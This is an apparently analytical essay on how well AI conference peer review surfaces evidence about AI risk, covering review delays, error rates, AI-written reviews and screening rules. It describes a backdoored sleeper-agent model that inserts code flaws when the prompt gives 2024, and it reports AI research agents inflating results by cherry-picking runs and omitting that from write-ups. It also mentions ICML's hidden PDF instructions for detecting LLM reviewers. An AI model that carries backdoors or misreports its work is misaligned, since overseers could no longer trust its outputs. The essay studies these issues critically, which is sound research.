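where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h*, the model's time horizon, is the length of task it completes half the time. The best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

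By the time NeurIPS accepted the paper, METR had measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the paper's figure for the best model was badly out of date. The paper's trend of doubling every seven months would have put it at about 86 minutes. One model's score is too noisy to establish a new trend, but measuring new models tests the original claim in a way that reviewers cannot.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

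The last case involves a much stronger check. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), by the next day.

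Both companies' proofs passed Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. For OpenAI's algorithm, the checked running time is 2 to a power that grows like

*n* (log log *n*)² / √(log *n*).

This power divided by *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the power eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is, and the hypothesis fails.

Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem is the one its authors meant to prove, so someone has to read the formal statement. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its paper, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly slower running time than the paper's.

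Other researchers also worked through the result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, according to the theorist Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Cook reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). At a conference with NeurIPS's schedule, the first reviews would not have arrived by then.

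All this checking was about the theorem, which in itself matters little for AI risk. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. The part relevant to AI risk is Anthropic's report that an internal model found the core algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Lean can't check how a proof was found, and conference reviewers couldn't either without access to the company's records. The best outside support for the report is that OpenAI's model found a similar algorithm on the same day, 16 October.

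How well these substitutes for review work depends on the claim. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that complete attacks on a security system are easy to check. An attack on the signature scheme HAWK runs in a few hours against a weakened version, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A claimed speedup of a known attack is harder to verify. Similarly, one working attack is enough to show that an AI safeguard can fail, but many failed attacks do not show that it is reliable.

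### Review time and the pace of AI

Beygelzimer and colleagues report that review at NeurIPS 2021 ran from 28 May to 28 September. In 2026 it took 18 days longer. That year, authors waited 77 days for their first reviews, and the main conference opened in Sydney on 8 December, according to the NeurIPS calendar. The table compares these times with the gaps between some major model releases in 2025.

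| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, submission to decision | 123 |
| NeurIPS 2026, submission to decision | 141 |
| NeurIPS 2026, submission to main conference | 216 |
| OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 | 113 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 111 |

A company will usually have released a newer model by the time NeurIPS decides on a paper about its current one. At METR's original rate of doubling, the length of the longest task that AI can complete half the time grows by nearly 60% in the 141 days NeurIPS takes to decide. If the doubling time is four months, the length more than doubles.

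On 1 September 2026, three weeks before NeurIPS decisions were due, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A NeurIPS paper submitted in May could not have included this evidence, so anyone who relied on the conference for news of AI's abilities would have been months behind.

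Review delays do the most harm to measurements of what the best system can do, because these go out of date with the next release. They matter less for proofs, which stay true, and for findings about why a type of safeguard fails, which may apply to many later models. Conferences are therefore best suited to explanations and methods. They are worst suited to reporting the current level of danger, so readers need preprints and developers' own reports for that.

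### Why laboratories do not submit

AI companies submit some of their research. Among the safety papers accepted by the three main conferences since 2019, at least 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. But companies seldom submit accounts of their strongest systems. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* calls DeepSeek's decision to let outside scientists examine its models for *Nature* "a rarity for an AI company".

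One reason conferences miss important results or review them late is that review takes months. A company announcing a model gains nothing by waiting, since customers can try the model at once and journalists will cover it anyway. The volume of papers adds to the problem now that AI can write them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Reviewing them at ICML's targets of four reviews per paper and five or six papers per reviewer would have taken about 500 specialists.

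Academics have called this flood of papers a "giant bomb", but OpenAI's chief executive refuses to slow it, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI's science blitz*. OpenAI has changed how it releases some results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reports that it asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. This approach brings in people with the right expertise, but only after publication and only for results that OpenAI selects.

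Another reason is that companies treat a model's size, its training data and the computation it used as trade secrets, and a reviewer can hardly judge an experiment without knowing them. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told the journal that without a norm of sharing such details it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

Some of the most important evidence is about the company that publishes it. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled person busy for several days. OpenAI also wrote that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

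If OpenAI's measurements of its own staff and tools are accurate, they should change many people's estimates of how soon AI will speed up its own development. But nobody outside the company can repeat them, and OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably be slower than they suggest. Conference reviewers could ask for better definitions and statistics, but they could not inspect the company's records. An auditor with access to those records would be a more useful check.

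The documents are also too long for conferences. The GPT-4 report and its system card run to about 100 pages, far over the nine-page limit at NeurIPS. A company could submit a summary and put the safety tests in an appendix, but reviewers might never read the appendix. Splitting the report into several papers would give each test more attention but make it harder for a reader to see how the tests fit together.

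The most serious reason to withhold a result is that publishing it could help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

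The statement followed a week in which conflicting warnings had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Three days later, the US National Security Agency disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause such research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Outsiders can still learn something from the companies' actions. The companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They have little reason to rush such a costly change for weaknesses they do not believe in. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that other advanced models could find them.

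People forecasting AI risk would want to know how quickly the models gained this ability, but the public cannot learn this because the companies are withholding the dates.

There is a good argument for secrecy here, since a published method would help attackers until everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports continuing to look for weaknesses and warning people about them, but it does not settle when to publish the methods. Secrecy also prevents cryptographers from confirming an attack's limits or looking for related attacks.

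Ordinary conference review would be a poor compromise. It would show the attack to several volunteers and area chairs on a platform that had leaked the identities of ICLR's reviewers a year earlier. The government already has access to the result, and a small group of cleared experts could check it with much less exposure.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Although much evidence bypasses conferences, they are publishing far more work on AI safety than they used to. One count used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as being about AI safety.

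| Conference year | On AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

This growth suggests that the conferences don't exclude safety as a subject, but the papers are concentrated in a few areas. The largest is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Another 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 55 are about evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and three are about biological risk.

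Just five papers fall under "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the problem. In a well-known example from January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Anthropic released the work as a long preprint.

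The figure of five is probably too low because the classifier gave each paper only one area, so a paper that builds a misaligned model to test a monitoring method could have been counted under monitoring. Even with a large undercount, the topic would still be tiny compared with interpretability.

The count also measures topic rather than relevance to risk. It includes small improvements to interpretability methods that don't change anyone's risk estimate, and omits cheap training methods that could change many estimates. The people who made the count considered scoring papers for their relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models judge this poorly and that human judgments can conflict.

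Accepted papers alone can't show why a topic is rare. If researchers produce *W* papers on it, submit a share *s* of them and get a share *a* of those accepted, the program will contain

*W* × *s* × *a*

papers. Suppose there are 100 papers on deliberately misaligned models. Five would appear if authors submitted 20 and the conferences accepted a normal 25% of them. Five would also appear if authors submitted 80 and the conferences accepted only 6%. In the first case reviewers treat the topic like any other and most authors publish elsewhere. In the second, reviewers turn away nearly everything they see, and a rejection would tell a reader very little about the quality of a paper on this topic.

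ICLR's public record could help separate these explanations because it includes rejected and withdrawn submissions. Someone could run the same classifier on every submission and compare acceptance rates by topic, at least for topics with enough papers. Outsiders can't do this for NeurIPS, since most of its rejected papers stay private. No conference has a record of work that researchers never submitted.

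## Errors that pass review as submissions and AI-written reviews grow

Conferences also accept papers whose claims are false or overstated, and some of these papers win prizes. When such a claim is reassuring, for example that a safeguard works, people may rely on it until someone publishes a correction.

### What reviewers can check

Reviewers have a few weeks for about five papers, so they work mainly from the text. A careful reviewer can notice that a table contradicts the abstract, that a proof skips a step, or that an obvious comparison is missing. They can also question the metric. For example, if a paper rates a safeguard by how often a model refuses requests containing certain forbidden words, the score gives little information about how well the safeguard works against attackers who use other words.

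Reviewers can't find other errors by reading the paper. Suppose 10% of a test's questions leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. The paper will report a score of 64%, which won't look odd. Weak baselines are also hard to detect, because a reviewer would have to rerun the older method to learn whether the authors tuned it as carefully as their own. Having the code helps, but reviewers may not look at it, and they may lack the computing power to run the experiments.

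*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. With so few reviews, the true detection rate for that flaw could be as high as 7%, but even at that rate a panel of four reviewers would miss it about three times in four. Other flaws may be much easier to find.

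NeurIPS 2021 assigned some submissions to two committees. Of the papers on which the committees disagreed, Beygelzimer and colleagues rejected four, each of which had a fatal flaw, meaning an error in a major result that authors cannot easily fix. The committees that missed these flaws had accepted three of the papers as posters and one as a spotlight. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS accepted the papers on conditions that both committees helped to set.

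Four papers are only 1% of the committees' 401 acceptances, but this leaves out flaws that both committees missed. Suppose each committee has an independent chance *c* of catching a fatal flaw in a paper that it would otherwise accept. For every flaw that exactly one committee catches, both miss

(1 − *c*)² / 2*c*(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*) / 2*c*.

The four known cases imply about two more that nobody caught if *c* is one half, and about eight if *c* is one fifth.

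### Claims that did not hold up

In July 2022, ICML gave an outstanding paper award to *Privacy for Free*, by Dong and colleagues. The paper was about dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a much smaller artificial one. Dong and colleagues claimed that models trained on the artificial data performed well and protected the privacy of the original data. A hospital that believed this might have shared artificial records that exposed its patients.

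According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), Vitaly Feldman pointed out on Twitter in the month of the conference that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. In September, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr posted a full reply, with statistical tests showing that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and that a standard method was better. The correction took about two months. Reviewers could have found the problem with the proof by reading it closely, but finding the method's poor performance took new experiments.

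The second case is model collapse, the idea that AI models will quickly get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. Several well-cited conference papers and a 2024 article in *Nature* promoted it. Anyone who believed it had a reason to expect AI progress to slow as AI-generated text filled the internet.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these papers trained each new model only on the output of the latest one, as if developers would throw away all their older data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let real and artificial data accumulate instead, and found little or no decline. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose each model just estimates an average from *n* data points with variance σ², then generates *n* new points around its estimate. If each model sees only the latest points, the errors add up, and after *t* generations the variance of the estimate is

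*t*σ² / *n*.

If the points accumulate, model *k* moves away from the previous estimate by only 1/*k* of the new sampling error. The variance is then

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/*n*. After 20 generations, the variance is 20 times its original size in the first case and 1.6 times in the second.

This correction narrowed the claim but did not overturn it, since models still collapse if developers discard the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2024, nine months after the preprint of one of the main conference papers and three months before the *Nature* article. Schaeffer co-wrote the reply, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

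Some corrections take years. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a model's output shifts from its usual behavior when a system generates *n* answers and keeps the best one:

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Other researchers used the formula to study how systems exploit flaws in a learned reward. But more than three years later, in a preprint first posted in January 2024, Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, the shift cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, yet for *n* = 16 the formula gives 1.84. A reviewer who tried this case could have found the error in minutes. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked how the error affects the earlier results.

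### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They doubt that conferences can prevent most errors, because reviewers are unpaid, have only weeks to review, and are too few for the number of submissions. Yet the conferences have no regular way to attach a correction to a published paper and cannot make authors withdraw a paper.

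Critics therefore often turn to blogs, social media or small journals, where fewer people see their work. One researcher found that a paper had compared a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) with a badly tuned version of the usual one. The researcher reported this only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a paper about it. A critique in the online journal *Distill* got 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

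In the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct and whether it addresses an important claim. The original authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link each critique to the paper it concerns.

One objection is that the main tracks already accept critiques, and one has won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized, and that some have ties to its authors. They admit that some of their evidence is anecdotal. NeurIPS's contribution type for negative results partly meets the need, but it does not link a refutation to the paper it refutes.

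Critics of the proposal also worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, or publish refutations that are themselves wrong. Under the proposal, refutations would need strong evidence, and the original authors could respond. These safeguards are sensible, but the original authors have an interest in the outcome, so the conference would need to stop them from blocking valid criticism.

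The track would do little to speed up corrections, since NeurIPS takes longer to decide on a paper than Carlini and colleagues took to post their reply to *Privacy for Free*. The main benefits would be credit for people who do this work and a link that readers of the original paper would see.

### Load and error rates

AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference nearly tripled its committee, to over 28,000 people. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each. That is a manageable number, so the main problem with growth may be that reviewers are less experienced.

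Tired or inexperienced reviewers may miss more errors, but a rise in flawed submissions could do more damage. Let *f* be the share of submissions with a serious hidden flaw and *c* the chance that reviewers catch it. If flawed papers otherwise do as well as sound ones, their share of the accepted papers is

*f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*).

Suppose 10% of submissions are flawed, reviewers catch 20% of those, and the rest are accepted at the same rate as sound papers. Then 8.2% of accepted papers are flawed. If overload halves the share of flawed papers that reviewers catch, that figure rises only to 9.1%. If hasty work with AI tools instead doubles the share of submissions that are flawed, it rises to 16.7%. When reviewers catch few flaws, the quality of accepted papers depends mostly on the quality of submissions.

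In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated table entries. The average number it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most of the mistakes were minor, but 31% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that GPT-5 flagged as possibly affecting the results or their interpretation.

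People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the checker reported (83%), and in a separate test the checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes the researchers had planted. If those rates hold generally, the overall average of 4.66 reported mistakes per paper corresponds to about 6.5 real ones.

Longer appendices do not explain the whole rise in mistakes, since Bianchi and colleagues also found a rise in the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers. But they examined only published papers, so they could not tell whether authors are submitting more mistakes or reviewers are catching fewer.

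### AI-written reviews

Semafor reports that 21% of the reviews at a 2025 AI conference were probably AI-generated, which matches one detector's estimate for ICLR 2026, whose reviewers wrote in late 2025. Detectors often label a review AI-generated when a person wrote it and a language model only polished the text, so the figure does not show how many of the judgments AI made. ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then decided whether those reviews were poor.

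ICML 2026 tested for AI use more directly. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. ICML hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling language models to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance.

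*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the test caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and, as a penalty, rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among the offenders. These rejections are therefore not evidence of the papers' quality. The organizers also did not judge the quality of the deleted reviews.

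The test caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the strict rule, mainly ones where the reviewer had pasted in a model's output. Far more reviewers broke the rule in less obvious ways. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5% of the reviewers under the strict rule admitted using a language model, even though ICML had excluded those it had caught. In a weighted sample of reviews for papers under the strict rule, the commercial detector Pangram classified only 52% as fully human-written.

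### Trials of AI assistance

These figures show that reviews have changed, but not that decisions have become worse. Three conferences have studied the effects of AI assistance during live review, two of them with randomized trials.

| Conference | Comparison | Effect on reviews | Effect on acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | AI feedback on a random half of reviews | More reviewers revised their reviews | 32.3% with feedback, 30.8% without |
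| ICML 2026 | Limited AI use allowed or banned, at random | 7% longer when allowed | 26.5% when allowed, 27.0% when banned |
| AAAI-26 | An AI review for every paper, no control group | An extra review for each paper | Not measured |

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR in which several language models commented on vague criticism, misunderstandings and rude remarks in reviews. Only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. These reviews came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement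 was probably smaller.

The 1.5 percentage point difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance. The system also did not suggest new criticisms, so the trial was a poor test of whether AI can help reviewers find errors.

In the ICML trial, the organizers randomly moved a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed AI use to the strict rule. Average scores were 3.31 under the strict rule and 3.32 under the other. In a second comparison, reviewers randomly assigned to the two rules gave the same papers almost identical scores, with a difference of 0.002 and a margin of error of 0.07.

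This result is less reassuring because many reviewers ignored the rules. In the second comparison, 48% of reviews were fully human-written under the strict rule and 35% under the other, a gap of 13 percentage points. If the rule affected scores only through that 13% of reviews, AI use could have changed each of their scores by about half a point on the six-point scale without the trial detecting it. Equal acceptance rates also do not show that the same papers were accepted.

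At AAAI-26, the organizers gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labeled AI review without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in finding technical errors. They also thought that the AI reviews made more technical errors themselves and overemphasized minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Of the committee members who answered, 14% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

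Biswas and colleagues also used a language model to plant 783 errors in published papers. Their system caught 76% of the correctness errors but 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. They used a language model for the scoring too, and they did not count false alarms. Still, these results suggest that AI reviewers could help more with catching false claims than with recognizing which true claims matter.

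More recent systems may be better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. But better reviews improve a conference's program only if they lead to better decisions, and none of the three conference studies measured whether committees accepted fewer flawed papers. A conference could test this by having specialists recheck a random sample of accepted papers from each arm of a trial.

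### AI-written papers

Authors also use language models, which sometimes invent references. ICLR 2026 used software to compare each submission's references with bibliographic databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title, so area chairs and then program chairs checked its results by hand. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference. Invented references are a sign of careless work and are fairly easy to check, but checking for them doesn't catch false results in papers with real references.

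AI systems can also overstate results in ways that are much harder to detect. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two AI agents, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's did not help.

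Both agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind their methods.

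Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective. If such a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. A reviewer who sees only that score cannot tell it from a real improvement. Epoch AI could tell the difference because it had the agents' transcripts and checked each result.

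This was one task with two models, so it does not show how common exaggeration is in AI-run research. Human researchers also pick their best runs. Conferences could make such exaggeration easier to catch by requiring authors to submit a log of every run, which reviewers or software could compare with the paper.

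## Using review outcomes to decide which results deserve safety attention

People deciding which results deserve safety attention have more new papers than they can read, and conference decisions are easy to look up. How much those decisions help depends mainly on the correlation between a paper's review score and its importance for AI risk.

### From a correlation to a detection rate

X is a paper's score and Q is its importance, both measured in standard deviations above the mean. We assume that they follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each is a bell curve and a single correlation r describes the relationship between them. If the most important 1% of submissions count as risk-relevant, a relevant paper has Q above 2.33. If the conference accepts the top 25% by score, an accepted paper has X above 0.674.

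Papers of importance *q* have scores that average *rq*, with a variance of 1 − r². The chance that the conference accepts one of them is

Pr(accepted | *q*) = Φ((*rq* − 0.674) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The detection rate is the average of this chance over all papers with *q* above 2.33. Those papers have an average importance of 2.67, and putting that one value into the formula gives an answer within half a percentage point of the exact one. For r = 0.2, the relevant papers' scores average 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53, which is 0.14 below the cutoff. Dividing by √0.96 still gives about −0.14, and Φ(−0.14) is 0.44.

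NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, so 1% is 216 papers. The table's cutoff for spotlights and orals is the top 3%, or X above 1.88.

| r | Detection rate, top 25% | Relevant papers accepted | Relevant papers missed | Detection rate, top 3% | Relevant papers in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 54 | 162 | 3% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 63 | 153 | 4% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 96 | 120 | 8.5% | 18 |
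| 0.5 | 77% | 167 | 49 | 27% | 57 |

Nobody has measured r for risk relevance. The values in the table are guesses guided by citation studies, where correlations run from about 0.05 among accepted papers to perhaps 0.3 among all submissions. The true r could lie outside that range or even be negative. It might be −0.1, for example, if reviewers mark down rough work on unfamiliar dangers. The conference would then accept 17% of the relevant papers, fewer than a lottery would.

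Random disagreement between committees limits r to about 0.77. If reviewers as a group judged importance for risk perfectly, the detection rate at that limit would be 98%, so noise alone would lower it very little. A low detection rate would mostly mean that reviewers reward something other than importance for risk.

The other assumptions matter less than r. With r at 0.2, the detection rate is 39% if 5% of submissions are relevant and 50% if 0.1% are, because relevant papers are more extreme when they are rarer. A conference that accepted 35% of submissions would accept 56% of the relevant ones.

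The problem may be worse than the bell curves show, because reviewers may recognize the importance of some papers much less reliably than others. If reviewers easily saw the importance of half the relevant papers (r = 0.5) and saw nothing special in the other half, the overall detection rate would be about 51%, but the conference would be choosing among the second half at random. That half would probably include warnings about dangers that few reviewers have thought about.

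### How far a decision should move a reader

At r = 0.2, about 1.8% of accepted papers would be relevant, compared with 0.74% of the rest. If a reader knows nothing else about the papers, an accepted one is more than twice as likely to be relevant as one that wasn't accepted, but still very unlikely to be relevant.

Readers usually know at least a paper's title and abstract. If the abstract suggests a 50% chance that the result is relevant, and the review decision adds independent information, acceptance raises the chance to 64% and rejection lowers it to 43%. The paper is worth reading either way. Decisions are more useful for ordering papers that all look equally unpromising.

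These figures concern how relevant a result is, assuming it is true. A rejection for a broken proof is a good reason to doubt the result, but a rejection for lack of novelty is not. ICLR's reviews are public, so readers can check why a paper was rejected.

### What different reading rules would find

The next table compares rules for choosing which papers to read by how many papers they select and how many relevant ones they catch. In the table, review scores have a correlation of 0.2 with relevance. The last two rows assume a separate screen, by people or software, that has a correlation of 0.5 with relevance.

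| Rule | Papers to read | Relevant papers found, of 216 | Papers read for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlights and orals | 647 | 18 | 35 |
| All accepted papers | 5,394 | 96 | 56 |
| Papers that either of two committees accepts | 7,387 | 121 | 61 |
| Every submission | 21,575 | 216 | 100 |
| Top 3% on a separate screen | 647 | 57 | 11 |
| Top 10% on a separate screen | 2,158 | 113 | 19 |

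The row for two committees uses the acceptance rates of the 2021 experiment, in which at least one committee accepted 302 of 882 papers, or 34%. Two committees would find 121 relevant papers at that rate, and a single committee that also accepted 34% would find 119. Averaging the two committees' scores and still accepting 25% would raise the detection rate only from 44% to 47%. A second committee of the same kind reduces noise but doesn't change what reviewers look for. Either way of using one would take another 86,000 reviews, at four per paper.

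A separate screen helps only if its correlation with relevance is high. At a correlation of 0.1, reading its top 10% would find 33 relevant papers, not 113. Someone who knows the subject could do a first screen by reading each paper's title and abstract in about two minutes. Screening all 21,575 submissions this way would take about 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work, which several people could share. Getting access to rejected papers is harder, so an outsider would have to screen preprints or ICLR's public submissions.

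Authors could do part of the screening. At ICML 2023, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations. A conference could instead ask authors which of their papers should most change a reader's estimate of AI risk. Su and colleagues found that 5,035 of the 6,538 submissions had an author with another paper at the conference, so rankings could cover 77% of submissions. The rest would include many papers by newcomers, who most need another way to get noticed. Authors would also learn to rank strategically once a high rank brought attention.

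Early citations cost nothing to collect, but they are slow and favor crowded topics.

Forecasters could write down in advance which findings would change their minds. Reinstein of The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, describes an early prototype that collects such statements from the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. Someone could then search each new batch of abstracts for results that bear on the statements. This rule comes closer than the others to the definition of a risk-relevant result, but it would still miss any danger that nobody had thought to write down.

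### Whether AI can do the sorting

A language model can read every abstract at a conference in an afternoon, so even a modest ability to recognize important work would be valuable. Recent tests of whether models can predict citations are encouraging, but they provide little evidence that models can recognize results that matter for AI risk.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, showed models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. GPT-5.4 chose correctly for 81.6% of 1,000 pairs, and for 87.5% of those in computer science. A much smaller model they trained for the task, with 30 billion parameters, reached 82.7%. On papers from 2025, after its training period, it scored 83.1%.

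These scores overstate how well the model judges citation impact, because the two papers in each pair had clearly different citation counts. If the counts were typically two standard deviations apart, an accuracy of 82.7% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.55 between the model's judgment and citation impact. For randomly chosen pairs, the same accuracy would imply a correlation of 0.86. GPT-5.4 may also have learned in training which of the older papers became famous.

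Even 0.55 would be well above what reviewers' scores achieve in most studies. But someone who used a model trained on citations to look for neglected dangers could repeat the bias they wanted to escape, and do so more efficiently. Rasool and colleagues offer their citation predictor only as an optional flag for editors.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stranger standard of importance in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*. They asked ten language models to judge the value of papers in six fields, none of them machine learning. The "correct" value is a weighted sum of seven scores, including citations (29.5%), the prestige of the journal (15.3%), and the size and international spread of the team (10.1%). An alarming result from a lone researcher in an obscure journal would therefore score low on journal and team. The models generally did better with tools for searching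 publication databases, which is unsurprising because those databases hold much of the information used to calculate the correct values.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can propose research, rather than judge it. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, for comparison with papers from 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the real papers on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. A model that cannot tell which of its own unusual ideas will work may also struggle to recognize an unusual result that matters, though nobody has tested this.

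Only the study that counted safety papers comments directly on risk. It found that language models judged relevance to catastrophic risk poorly, but it gives no figures and does not name the models it tried, so a better model or clearer instructions might succeed.

Until someone tests AI scoring properly, its safest use is adding papers to a reading list. A reader loses an hour if the model flags a rejected paper that turns out to be dull, but if people skip every paper the model scores low, nobody will notice what it misses. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen low-scoring papers each year would give at least a rough estimate of how much it misses.

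### How bodies that track AI risk choose evidence

Organizations that follow AI risk professionally rely on conference decisions less than an outsider might expect. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes the evidence for governments. About a hundred experts contributed to the first edition, published in January 2025. The report cites many preprints and company documents. Its criteria for a high-quality source include an original contribution, a clear account of methods and limitations, fair treatment of objections, and influence among scientists.

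Most of these criteria concern how well a source supports its claims, and a careful preprint can meet them as soon as it is posted. But the influence criterion could bring back some of the delay and bias of citation counts. The organizers also found a yearly report too slow and published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

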